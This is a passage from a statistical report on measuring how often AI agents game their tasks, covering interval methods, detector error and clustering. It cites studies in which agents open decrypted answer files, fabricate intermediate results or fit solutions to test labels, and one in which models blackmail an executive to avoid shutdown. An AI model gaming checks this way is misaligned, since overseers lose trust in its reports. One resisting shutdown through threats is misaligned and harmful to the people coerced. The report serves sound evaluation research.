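The constant-chance model also implies that gaming once does not make an agent more likely to game again. But *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that gaming tended to recur once it had begun. The paper used 20 sequences of ten Wordle games with each of three models: GPT-5-codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It left out Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 because they showed no gaming in this set-up.

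This pattern may have arisen because the agents learned where to find the answer, or because some sequences were more prone to gaming from the start. The delay before the first use favours learning, as does a reasoning trace in which Gemini recalled using the decrypted answer file in the previous game and considered doing so again. An agent that remembers where the answer is doesn't have to search for it again, which is enough to explain the repetition without calling gaming "addictive", as the paper does.

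Memory can make an agent game its task much more often. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of discovering the file in each game and always uses it from then on. It will use the file in 10% of first games and 65% of tenth games, or 41% of all games. Without memory, it would use the file in only 10% of all games. In both cases, 65% of the ten-game sequences would contain some gaming (own arithmetic).

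The published rate therefore depends on what is counted. The benchmark's main results count a sequence of three games as gaming if the agent gamed any of them. An agent with an independent 10% chance of gaming each one would have a rate of 27% on this measure (own arithmetic), which is not comparable with a rate for single games.

### Longer chains and harder tasks

Thaman measured gaming on chains of up to seven steps, in which each step uses the results of earlier ones. The rate was low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. If the chance of gaming were the same at every step, 8.1% at length five would mean about 1.7% per step, and the rate would climb steadily from 6.5% at length four to 11.2% at length seven (own arithmetic). A constant chance per step therefore doesn't account for the jump or the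 plateau.

Thaman attributes the jump at the fifth step to a change in what the agent can check. In the first four steps, the agent can check its own results, for example by counting rows or validating a file's format. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against something the agent can't see, such as hidden test data or a memory limit that the grader measures. A shortcut may become more attractive once the agent can't confirm that honest work will pass. In support, Thaman notes that the jump appears in all four task families.

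This explanation is plausible, but every chain of five steps includes the new type of step, so the results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of step type. Moving a step with hidden checks to the second position would separate them, as would comparing how often agents game each step when they do it alone. Thaman also reports that gaming generally rises with length in chains of much simpler tasks, though at lower rates. Those tasks don't have the same change at step five, so something else probably contributes to the rise. One possible cause is that longer chains offer new ways to game. The most common exploit in the chains was fabricating intermediate results to skip earlier work, which is impossible with only one step.

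The samples are also small. Thaman ran five chains of each length per model, so one model's rate at one length can only be a multiple of 20%. Across 13 models there were 65 chains of each length, and a rate of 8.1% corresponds to about five gaming chains (own arithmetic). A few more or fewer gaming chains could create or remove much of the jump.

A second comparison by Thaman gives a better test of the per-step model. The benchmark has standard and hard versions of each step. The hard versions have more data, more decoy files and tighter limits, but the same shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. If the chance of gaming per call were constant, a model with a gaming rate of P on the standard versions would have a rate of 1 − (1 − P)^(23/12) on the hard ones. The table compares this prediction (calculated for this report)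 with the measured rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Standard rate (%) | Predicted hard rate (%) | Measured hard rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The prediction is within three percentage points of the observed rate for all seven models in the benchmark with standard rates above 3%, so the extra steps alone could account for the increase in these models. The prediction is too low for all six models with standard rates below 1%. Their average rate rose about sixfold, from 0.5% to 3.0%, while the predicted rise was slightly less than twofold.

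Thaman interprets the results to mean that training keeps these models honest only while the honest solution remains manageable. Chance could explain each individual increase from near zero, so the evidence is the pattern across models. The comparison is also rough because the figures of 12 and 23 calls are medians for the whole benchmark and may not fit each model.

Difficulty can increase gaming without making the honest route longer. In another experiment, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to as few as two. This shortens the honest game, yet the gaming rate rose with difficulty across most models and games. Difficulty can therefore raise h, and a study that compares short, easy tasks with long, hard ones will mix the effect of difficulty with the effect of length.

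### Where in a run the outcome is decided

At any point in a run, there is some chance that the agent will end up gaming the task, given everything so far. This chance starts at the task's gaming rate p and becomes 0 or 1 by the end. Before each token, it equals the average of the values it could take after that token, weighted by the probability of each possible token. A token matters to the outcome only as much as it changes this chance. Researchers can estimate the chance by stopping a run at a fixed point, generating many continuations from there and calculating the share that end in gaming.

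Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled model reasoning in a scenario where an AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Removing a sentence once often didn't eliminate its idea, because the model could return to it later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text altogether.

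Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and their absence hardly changed the outcome. Sentences in which the model made a plan, such as emailing the executive to threaten exposure, had a larger effect. The researchers found this difference only with the stricter measure, which checks whether a removed idea comes back. Without that check, all types of sentence appeared about equally important.

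In another experiment in the paper, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning texts that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied increasingly long beginnings of each text into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations from each beginning. The share of wrong answers usually grew gradually as more of the text was included, rather than jumping at any one sentence.

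The last step before an outcome may have little effect on it. When Macar and colleagues had a model assess job applicants, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had a minuscule effect of its own, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Similarly, when an agent games a task by opening an answer file, it may already have written a plan that made this almost certain.

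The tokens a model is most uncertain about do not necessarily matter. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "company" and "company's", where the model may be uncertain even though the two mean nearly the same thing. The paper therefore proposes substituting tokens and generating continuations to see which choices affect the result.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) shows this for one long solution to a mathematics problem by sampling 16 continuations from each of many points. The estimated chance of a correct answer moved between 62% and 100% early in the solution, while the model set up a calculation, made errors and repaired them. Later, every continuation was correct, although the model was still uncertain about its wording. An estimate of 62% from 16 continuations has a standard error of 12 percentage points (own arithmetic), so some of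 the early movement may be noise. The long later stretch without a failure is stronger evidence that the outcome had been settled.

These studies make it doubtful that the first differing token generally decides an agent's outcome, since that token may only change the wording. But they concern blackmail, hiring, quiz questions and mathematics, and the researchers resampled text without tool replies in between. To resample a gaming agent's run, researchers would have to restore the files and running programs at each starting point as well as the text. A command that reveals a loophole might then cause a more sudden change than anything in the model's reasoning.

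### Do longer runs have more variance?

Bjarnason and colleagues argue that early differences grow over a run and that longer trajectories therefore have more variance, although elsewhere they write only that this "might" be so. They did not compare short runs with long ones to test it. The claim is reasonable for the text of a run, which has more chances to differ as the run goes on. It does not follow for a yes-or-no outcome such as gaming, because the variance p(1 − p) depends only on the gaming rate p, so length can affect the variance only by changing p. Two agents that each game 10% of the time have the same variance, even if one follows nearly the same path every time and the other's path varies widely.

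Longer runs can raise or lower the variance. If h is constant at 0.1%, going from 20 to 100 steps raises the variance from 0.019 to 0.086. At 3,000 steps, the gaming rate is 95% and the variance is back down to 0.047. For a study with 100 rollouts, going from 20 to 100 steps raises the standard error from 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points but lowers it from 70% to 31% of the gaming rate (own arithmetic). Longer runs would thus make a rare behaviour easier to measure in relative terms.

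Branching affects how much of the variance lies within tasks and how much lies between them. If every run of a task followed the same path, the task's outcome would never change, and all of the variance would lie between tasks. When runs branch, some tasks have gaming rates between 0 and 100%, and repeated passes through the same tasks give different totals. Longer runs could increase the spread in those totals by moving more tasks' gaming rates towards 50%, but they would affect it only through those rates.

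The argument does not apply to outcomes that can take more than two values. Zhong and colleagues measured how much agents improved scientific models in 12 hours and found average gains of 4.4% to 10.4% for the four agents. They did not rank the agents by these averages because long runs varied from one to the next. The variance in the size of an improvement could well grow with the length of the run. The same is true of the number of gaming commands in a run, which reached 383 in one trajectory collected for *Aligning Autoresearch*.

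## What does a count of few or no gaming runs say about the true rate?

In some studies, a model games its tasks in few or none of its runs. A count of zero rules out high rates of gaming, but it does not show that the agent never games its tasks. An agent that games 1% of the time could easily produce twenty honest runs in a row, while the odds of that for an agent that games half the time would be about one in a million (own arithmetic).

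The formulas below assume that rollouts are independent. Repeated runs of the same task usually are not independent, so the limits are often too tight.

### Zero gaming runs and the rule of three

If an agent's gaming rate is p, the chance that all n rollouts are honest is (1 − p)^n. A common upper limit for p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

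Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table compares this approximation with the exact limits for studies in which every rollout was honest (own arithmetic).

| Rollouts | Rule of three, 3/n (%) | One-sided 95% upper limit (%) | Two-sided 95% upper limit (%) |
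|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.0 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The 13.9% in the first row means that an agent with a higher gaming rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing 20 honest rollouts. It does not mean that this agent's rate has a 5% probability of being above 13.9%, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before the study. A Bayesian analysis that treats all rates as equally likely at the start gives nearly the same limit, 13.3% (own arithmetic). Starting with good evidence that similar agents rarely game their tasks would give a lower limit.

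The same equation shows how many rollouts a study needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one gaming run:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one gaming run, a study needs 59 rollouts if the true rate is 5%, 299 if it is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. At a true rate of 1%, a study of 100 rollouts will see one gaming run on average, but it has a 37% chance of seeing none (own arithmetic).

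In Thaman's main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had a gaming rate of 0%, with an upper limit of 1.3%. That limit is consistent with about 275 observations per model, counting six steps in each of 40 task instances, plus 35 chains. Counting each instance's six steps as one observation would raise the limit to 4.8% (own arithmetic). Both limits apply only to those tasks, and both models gamed some of the hard versions.

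A count of zero is also uninformative if the agent hardly attempted the task. Neither judge used by Prasad and colleagues found gaming in Kimi K2.5's 60 runs on the near-duplicate tasks, which would give a one-sided upper limit of 4.9% (own arithmetic). But the agent logged no experiments in the 30 of those runs whose prompt warned against invalid shortcuts. The researchers could not tell whether it had made little effort or its provider had returned empty or cut-off responses. When they asked it to assess the validity of each experiment, Kimi K2.5 logged experiments in all 17 runs across the three task families, and a judge found gaming in 12 of those runs.

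### One-sided and two-sided limits

The last two columns of the table differ in how they divide the 5% risk of error. A one-sided upper limit puts all of it on one side, so the limit falls below the true rate in at most 5% of studies. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% for an upper limit that is too low and 2.5% for a lower limit that is too high. With no gaming runs, the two-sided interval's upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025 and is about 3.7/n. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives the exact form, 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

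Whether to use a one-sided limit or a two-sided interval depends on the question. If a company wants to know only whether an agent's gaming rate is below 1%, a one-sided limit is appropriate, and 299 rollouts are enough if all are honest. If a researcher wants to estimate the rate and would have reported a lower limit after finding some gaming, a two-sided interval is appropriate, and supporting the same claim takes 368 honest rollouts (own arithmetic).

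Researchers should choose between a one-sided limit and a two-sided interval before they see the count. Suppose a team plans a two-sided interval but switches to the one-sided limit whenever it finds no gaming. Its upper limit can then be too low 5% of the time and its lower limit too high 2.5% of the time, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 92.5% (own arithmetic). Published limits for a count of zero are hard to compare unless each study reports which kind it used. Thaman's 1.3% is two-sided, and the one-sided limit for the same data would be 1.1%.

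### Why the normal approximation fails for small counts

The usual interval, called the Wald interval, is the observed fraction plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes the count follows a symmetrical bell curve. This is reasonable when many gaming runs and many honest ones are expected, but when only one or two gaming runs are expected, the distribution is lopsided and stops at zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value in evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 observations). Even with 100 observations, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often in smaller datasets.

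Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed data, also fell short. If all 20 observed rollouts are honest, for example, every resample contains only honest rollouts, so the interval has zero width, like the Wald interval.

These simulations probably understate the problem for rare gaming, because only about one in 20 of the simulated rates was below 5%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) found that with 24 observations and a true rate of 1%, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 21.4% of the time. This equals the chance of seeing at least one event in 24 observations. In the other 78.6% of studies, the count is zero and the interval shrinks to a point at zero, so it misses the true rate (own arithmetic).

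Many rollouts do not guarantee a good interval either. McGrath and Burke found that coverage was 45.2% with about 600 observations and a true rate of 0.1%, because more than half of such studies record no events. The expected number of gaming runs matters more than the total number of rollouts. With at least 14 rollouts, the Wald interval extends below zero if the count of gaming runs is one, two or three, but not if it is four or more (own arithmetic).

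### Three better intervals, for one gaming run in 35

Thaman ran 35 chains of tasks per model. If a model gamed one of 35 independent chains, the observed rate would be 2.9%. Three standard methods give more sensible intervals for this result than the Wald formula.

The Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count of one or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count of one or more would have a probability of 2.5%. For one gaming run in 35, these limits solve

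(1 − p)^35 + 35p(1 − p)^34 = 0.025 (upper limit)

1 − (1 − p)^35 = 0.025 (lower limit)

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but changes the standard error. Instead of calculating it from the observed fraction, Wilson's method tests each possible rate p using the standard error that p itself would produce. It keeps every p within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed fraction. For k gaming runs in n rollouts, the result is

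(k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96/(n + 3.84) × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a distribution of plausible rates, Beta(½, ½), that puts extra weight near 0 and 1. After k gaming runs out of n, this distribution becomes Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. When k is zero, the lower limit is conventionally set to zero, as *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes.

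The table gives the two-sided 95% intervals for one gaming run in 35 (own arithmetic).

| Method | Lower limit (%) | Upper limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −2.7 | 8.4 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.07 | 14.9 |
| Wilson | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| Jeffreys | 0.3 | 12.6 |

With the three better methods, the upper limit is four to five times the observed rate. A chart could easily hide this if its error bars show only one standard error on each side, as AI companies' charts often do, according to Ian Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, even when the normal approximation works. Here they would run from almost zero to 5.7% (own arithmetic).

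Clopper–Pearson intervals are guaranteed to contain the true rate in at least 95% of studies, whatever that rate is, but they usually exceed 95% and so are wider than necessary. Wilson and Jeffreys intervals come close to 95% on average but can fall below it for particular rates. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), Wilson intervals for samples of 20 contained the true rate 95.3% of the time, averaged across the range of true rates, compared with 85.1% for Wald intervals.

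Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals that start with all rates equally likely, and they regard Clopper–Pearson as too conservative. Their advice is good for test scores, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, but less safe for rare gaming. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% and a study has 35 rollouts. There is a 16% chance of at least one gaming run, and even one puts Wilson's lower limit just above 0.5%, so the interval contains the true rate only 84% of the time. The Jeffreys interval's coverage similarly drops to about 90% when the true rate is just below 0.3% (own arithmetic).

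The Clopper–Pearson interval is therefore preferable when someone will rely on the limit, for example to argue that an agent's gaming rate is below a safety threshold. Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this kind of reason. Wilson is a good default for describing many rates side by side, since its formula is short and it gives a sensible interval at zero. Jeffreys suits researchers who want a short interval or already use Bayesian methods, but its upper limits can be too low for a safety claim. For 35 honest rollouts, its upper limit is 6.9%, compared with 10.0% for Clopper–Pearson (own arithmetic).

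The choice of interval matters less as the number of rollouts, n, grows. Thulin shows that the exact interval is wider than the other two by about 1/n on average, which is nearly three percentage points with 35 rollouts and a tenth of a point with 1,000.

### How many rollouts does a precise estimate need?

Estimating a low rate takes many more rollouts than showing that it is low. For a margin of error E on each side, the normal approximation gives

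n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

A study needs about 1,500 independent rollouts to estimate a 1% rate to within half a percentage point (own arithmetic). Thaman reports costs of $5 to $50 per episode with leading models, so 1,500 rollouts of one model would cost between $7,500 and $75,000.

A fixed margin of half a percentage point would be useless for a rate of 0.1%, so McGrath and Burke recommend setting the margin relative to the rate, between 10% and 50% of it. Estimating a rate to within half its value takes about 140 runs if the rate is 10%, 1,500 if it is 1% and 15,000 if it is 0.1%. Each of these samples would contain about 15 gaming runs, so the relative precision of an estimate of a low rate depends almost entirely on how many gaming runs a study collects. A margin of 20% of the rate would take nearly 100 gaming runs (own arithmetic).

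Even with 1,500 rollouts, "within half a point" is only approximate. McGrath and Burke found that the Wald interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time in this case. The uncertainty is also still lopsided. If 15 of 1,500 rollouts show gaming, the exact interval runs from 0.56% to 1.64%, so its upper limit is more than half a point above the observed 1%. Bringing the upper limit within half a point takes about 2,200 rollouts (own arithmetic). Because of this asymmetry, Thulin warns against treating half the width of such an interval as an error tolerance.

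To plan the number of rollouts, the team also has to guess the rate. If it expects 1% but the true rate is 3%, 1,500 rollouts will give a margin of almost 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.5 (own arithmetic). That may still be acceptable, since the wider margin is a smaller fraction of the rate.

### When the detector makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the detector is always right. A confidence interval for the flagged fraction doesn't account for false alarms or misses.

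Let s be the detector's sensitivity, the share of gaming rollouts that it flags, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of honest rollouts that it flags. If the true gaming rate is p, the expected share of flagged rollouts q is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

The first term comes from gaming and the second from false alarms. Solving for p gives a corrected estimate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose an agent games its task in 0.5% of runs, and the detector catches every case but also flags 1% of honest runs. In 1,000 runs, the detector will flag about five gaming runs and ten honest ones, so the observed rate will be about 1.5%, three times the true rate. Running the agent 100,000 times would give a very narrow interval around 1.5% but would not bring the estimate closer to 0.5% (own arithmetic).

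The correction formula recovers the 0.5% only if the researchers know f accurately. If they use 1.4% for f instead of 1%, the corrected rate falls to 0.1%, and at 1.5% it is about zero. To measure f that accurately, they would have to run the detector on thousands of rollouts they know are honest.

False alarms also add sampling error. Even if the researchers know f exactly, they need about three times as many rollouts to estimate the 0.5% as precisely as they could with a perfect detector (own arithmetic). Having people check every flagged rollout is often cheaper than running the extra ones. In the example, they would read about 15 rollouts, which would remove the false alarms but would not find any gaming that the detector missed.

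Gaming runs that a detector misses matter most when the count is zero. If a detector flags none of 300 rollouts, the one-sided upper limit of 1.0% applies to s × p, the rate of detected gaming, where s is the detector's sensitivity and p is the true gaming rate. If s is 70%, the upper limit on p is about 1.4% (own arithmetic).

### What the Reward Hacking Benchmark's audit can rule out

Thaman's benchmark uses fixed rules to flag gaming from logs of commands and file access. In the paper's audit of 50 flagged runs, three were honest. The paper treats this 6% as the false-positive rate, but the false-positive rate in the formula above is the share of honest runs that the rules flagged, which is much lower.

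The audit allows a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. The rules flagged 6.5% of runs in the ordinary test environment. If 6% of those flagged runs were honest, as in the audit, false alarms made up about 0.4% of all runs and about the same share of honest runs. The estimate is uncertain because the audit found only three false alarms in 50 flagged runs. The exact interval for the share of false alarms among flagged runs is 1.3% to 16.5%, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of roughly 0.1% to 1.1% (own arithmetic).

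For a model with a measured rate above 10%, such a false-positive rate makes little difference. For the four models with rates between 0.6% and 0.9%, it could account for about half of what the rules flagged, or even all of it. This doubt is greater because all three false alarms were flagged as possible answer leaks, which were also the main category for these four models. However, the rules flagged nothing in the main test for the two models with rates of 0%. If the false-positive rate were 0.4%, the chance of no false alarms in those two models' roughly 550 observations would be only about 10% (own arithmetic). The false-positive rate may therefore be lower, or it may vary between models.

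The audit also found no gaming in 50 unflagged runs, but that sample is too small to rule out many missed cases. The two-sided upper limit for the share of unflagged runs that contain gaming is 7.1%. Since unflagged runs are 93.5% of the total, at that limit the rules would have missed gaming in 6.6% of all runs, slightly more than they flagged. The true gaming rate would then be nearly 13%, and the rules' sensitivity would be just under a half. If that sensitivity also applied to the two Claude models, the upper limit on their gaming rate would rise from 1.3% to 2.8% (own arithmetic).

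This is the worst case the sample allows, and nothing in the audit suggests that it is true, but ruling it out would take far more than 50 runs. Someone would have to read about 600 unflagged runs and find no gaming to show, with a one-sided 95% limit, that fewer than 0.5% of such runs contain it (own arithmetic).

Thaman describes the reported rates as lower bounds because the rules may have missed some exploits. But the detector also raises false alarms, so a reported rate is below the true rate only if misses outnumber false alarms. That is uncertain for the models with very low rates.

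### Two judges on the same runs

Language-model judges can disagree by more than the sampling error. On the coin-flip tasks of Prasad and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 11.7% of the 420 runs to be gaming (49 runs), and GPT-5.4 judged 21.0% to be (88 runs). The Wilson intervals, 8.9% to 15.1% and 17.3% to 25.1%, do not overlap (own arithmetic). Both judges assessed the same runs, so the agents' behaviour cannot explain any of the difference. Each interval covers only the variation expected if the same judge assessed a new sample of runs.

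The judges agreed on 86.4% of these runs, but because both labelled most runs honest, two judges who labelled runs at random with the same overall frequencies would agree about 72% of the time (own arithmetic). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On the two other families of tasks, kappa was 0.89 and 0.94.

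Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to judges using different thresholds for noise. An honest solution to a coin-flip task should be right about half the time, so a judge has to decide how far above 50% a score must be to suggest gaming. In the smallest version of the task, the public test set has only 20 rows, so random guessing would score 65% or more about 13% of the time (own arithmetic). One judge may treat such a score as luck, and another may treat it as a sign that the agent fitted its solution to the public labels.

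The choice of judge affects comparisons between agents as well as the average. Claude Opus 4.6 found gaming in 8 of Gemini 3 Flash's 60 runs on these tasks, the same number it found for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 found it in 20 of Gemini 3 Flash's runs and 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Researchers can't correct either judge's rate without knowing which judge is right. GPT-5.4 flagged 88 runs as gaming and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49, with 41 runs flagged by both. If GPT-5.4's 88 runs were the true cases, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a sensitivity of 47%. If Claude Opus 4.6's 49 were the true cases, GPT-5.4 would have a false-positive rate of almost 13% (own arithmetic). The true number could also lie between 49 and 88, or outside that range if both judges make the same mistakes.

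Prasad and colleagues compared the judges with human labels. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 cases with clear verdicts. They deliberately chose difficult cases, including many on which the judges disagreed, so they caution that the result is not an unbiased estimate of accuracy. For the same reason, the result cannot be used to estimate the sensitivity or false-positive rate that the correction formula needs. Estimating those rates would require human labels for a random sample of runs, including many that neither judge flagged.

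## How much evidence do repeated runs on the same tasks add?

Suppose two agents both game 1% of their rollouts. The first has a 1% chance of gaming on every task, while the second always games one task in a hundred and never games the others. Closing the loophole in that kind of task would stop the second agent from gaming, but stopping the first would require changing the agent itself or checking every run. Someone whose daily work resembles the exploitable task would see the second agent game every time, even though its average rate is only 1%.

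Only repeated runs on the same tasks can distinguish the two agents. If each agent reran a task it had already gamed once, the first would have a 1% probability of gaming it again, and the second certainly would.

Repeated runs are a poor substitute for more tasks, though. Suppose a study runs each agent 100 times on ten randomly chosen tasks. The first agent will game about ten of its 1,000 runs. There is a 90% chance that the second agent games none of the ten tasks. All 1,000 of its runs would then be honest, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3%, well below the true rate of 1%. In the other 10% of such studies, the observed rate would be at least 10% (own arithmetic).

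### Variance between and within tasks

Let p_i be the agent's gaming rate on task i and p the average of these rates over all tasks. The within-task variance, σ_w², is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), and the between-task variance, σ_b², is the variance of the p_i. Since the average of p_i² is p² + σ_b², σ_w² = p − p² − σ_b², and so σ_w² + σ_b² = p(1 − p).

Now suppose a study draws n tasks at random and runs each one T times. A single task's observed fraction varies because tasks differ, which contributes σ_b², and because only T runs went into it, which contributes σ_w²/T. Averaging over n tasks divides both by n:

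Variance of the observed rate = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

Repeats shrink only the second term, so the first sets a floor that no number of repeats can lower.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Putting it into the variance formula gives

Variance of the observed rate = p(1 − p)/(nT) × [1 + (T − 1) × ICC]

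The part before the bracket is the variance the estimate would have if all nT rollouts were independent. The part in the bracket is what survey statisticians, who face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, call the design effect. Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent rollouts that would give an equally precise estimate.

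For 10 tasks with 30 rollouts each and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 300 rollouts provide about as much evidence as 19 independent ones. The table shows the effective sample size for other ways of allocating 300 rollouts (own arithmetic).

| Tasks × runs per task | ICC 0.1 | ICC 0.3 | ICC 0.5 | ICC 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 × 3 | 250 | 188 | 150 | 115 |
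| 30 × 10 | 158 | 81 | 55 | 37 |
| 10 × 30 | 77 | 31 | 19 | 12 |

As the number of repeats grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of tasks, n, divided by the ICC. With ten tasks and an ICC of 0.5, this limit is 20. Five runs of each task already give an effective sample size of about 17, so further runs add little.

The ICC matters most when no run shows gaming, but it can't be estimated from such data. A thousand honest runs are consistent with an agent that games every task at a tiny rate, and also with one that always games some kind of task outside the sample. A cautious analyst would therefore assume an ICC of 1 and count tasks instead of runs. With ten tasks and no gaming, the one-sided upper limit is 26%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 runs are counted as independent (own arithmetic).

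### Are the tasks fixed or a sample?

The error bar should include between-task variance only if the claim covers tasks outside the study. Suppose the observed gaming rate in the 10 × 30 study is 20% and the ICC is 0.5. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points for a claim about those ten tasks alone, because only the within-task variance counts, and 9.1 points for a claim about tasks of that kind in general. The simple binomial formula gives 2.3 points, which is too large for the first claim and far too small for the second (own arithmetic).

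A team that reruns the same test suite every night to see whether its agent has changed can treat the tasks as fixed, and so can a second laboratory that wants to know whether it should get the same result on the same benchmark. Wang compares this to a driving theory test with published questions, where only those questions matter. But a statement such as "this model games 20% of the time" is usually about the model's behaviour on tasks like these, so the choice of tasks is a source of error. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. With 100 tasks, a success rate of 50% and an ICC of 0.5, the choice of tasks would contribute a standard error of 3.5 points, however many times each task was run (own arithmetic).

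In an intermediate case, a team runs a random subset of a benchmark's tasks and makes a claim only about the whole benchmark. If it runs n of the N tasks, the between-task term is multiplied by about 1 − n/N. The term is zero when the team runs every task, but 94% of it remains when the team samples 50 questions from a set of 824 (own arithmetic).

Treating tasks as a sample means assuming, as Miller does for questions, that they come at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. That is hard to defend literally, because designers of gaming benchmarks do not draw tasks at random and often build a task around a particular loophole. The larger standard error then shows roughly how much the rate would change if the same designers wrote another set of tasks in the same way. It gives little information about how often an agent would game ordinary work. Including the between-task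 variance is still better than leaving it out, which would imply that another set of tasks would give the same rate.

### Clustered standard errors

The problem of related observations had a standard solution in the social sciences before Miller brought it to language-model evaluations. His clusters are groups of questions that belong together, such as several questions about one passage of text. The clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of answers in the same group:

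SE² (clustered) = SE² (simple) + (1/N²) × sum over pairs of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here N is the total number of answers, s_i and s_j are the scores of two different answers in one group, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the answers are unrelated, the products cancel out.

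Miller computed clustered and simple standard errors for Anthropic models on real benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the simple one was 0.44, a ratio of about three. The ratio was only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages. Squaring the MGSM ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which corresponds to an ICC of 0.28 among translations of the same problem (own arithmetic).

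Repeated runs of one task also form a cluster. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent and recommends averaging the scores for each question first. For gaming, each task's average is the fraction of its runs that gamed, and the standard error is the standard deviation of those fractions divided by the square root of the number of tasks. This includes both sources of variance without a separate estimate of the ICC. A bootstrap also works if it resamples whole tasks with all their runs.

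Tasks can also come in groups. If a benchmark has 50 tasks made from five templates, the same shortcut may work for every task from one template, which makes the template a better cluster than the task. But a standard error based on only five clusters is very uncertain.

### ICCs for success on agent tasks

The most direct measurements come from Mustahsan and colleagues, who ran models 64 times on each question of GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require reasoning, web search and other tools. The ICC ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across the eight set-ups they tried.

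GPT-4o had the lowest ICC, but even its repeated runs added much less evidence than their number suggests. By this report's calculation, its 1,664 runs on the 26 questions at the hardest level have a design effect of about 20, which gives an effective sample size of only 83.

The paper gives two formulas that conflict. Its first standard error, √(μ(1 − μ)/(nT)) for an accuracy of μ, treats every run as independent. Its later variance formula has the separate between-task and within-task terms derived above. For GPT-4o's 6.6% accuracy on the hardest level, the first formula would give an interval of 5.4% to 7.8% (own arithmetic), but the published interval is 1.0% to 12.2%. Like most of the paper's intervals, the published one matches the variation between questions. Using the first formula here would make the error bars almost five times too narrow.

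Mustahsan and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 "poor reliability". This label makes sense for predicting an agent's result on a particular task from a single run, but it is misleading for estimating an average rate, because each repeated run adds more information when the ICC is low. The first agent at the start of this section has an ICC of 0, so each repeated run adds as much information as a run on a new task.

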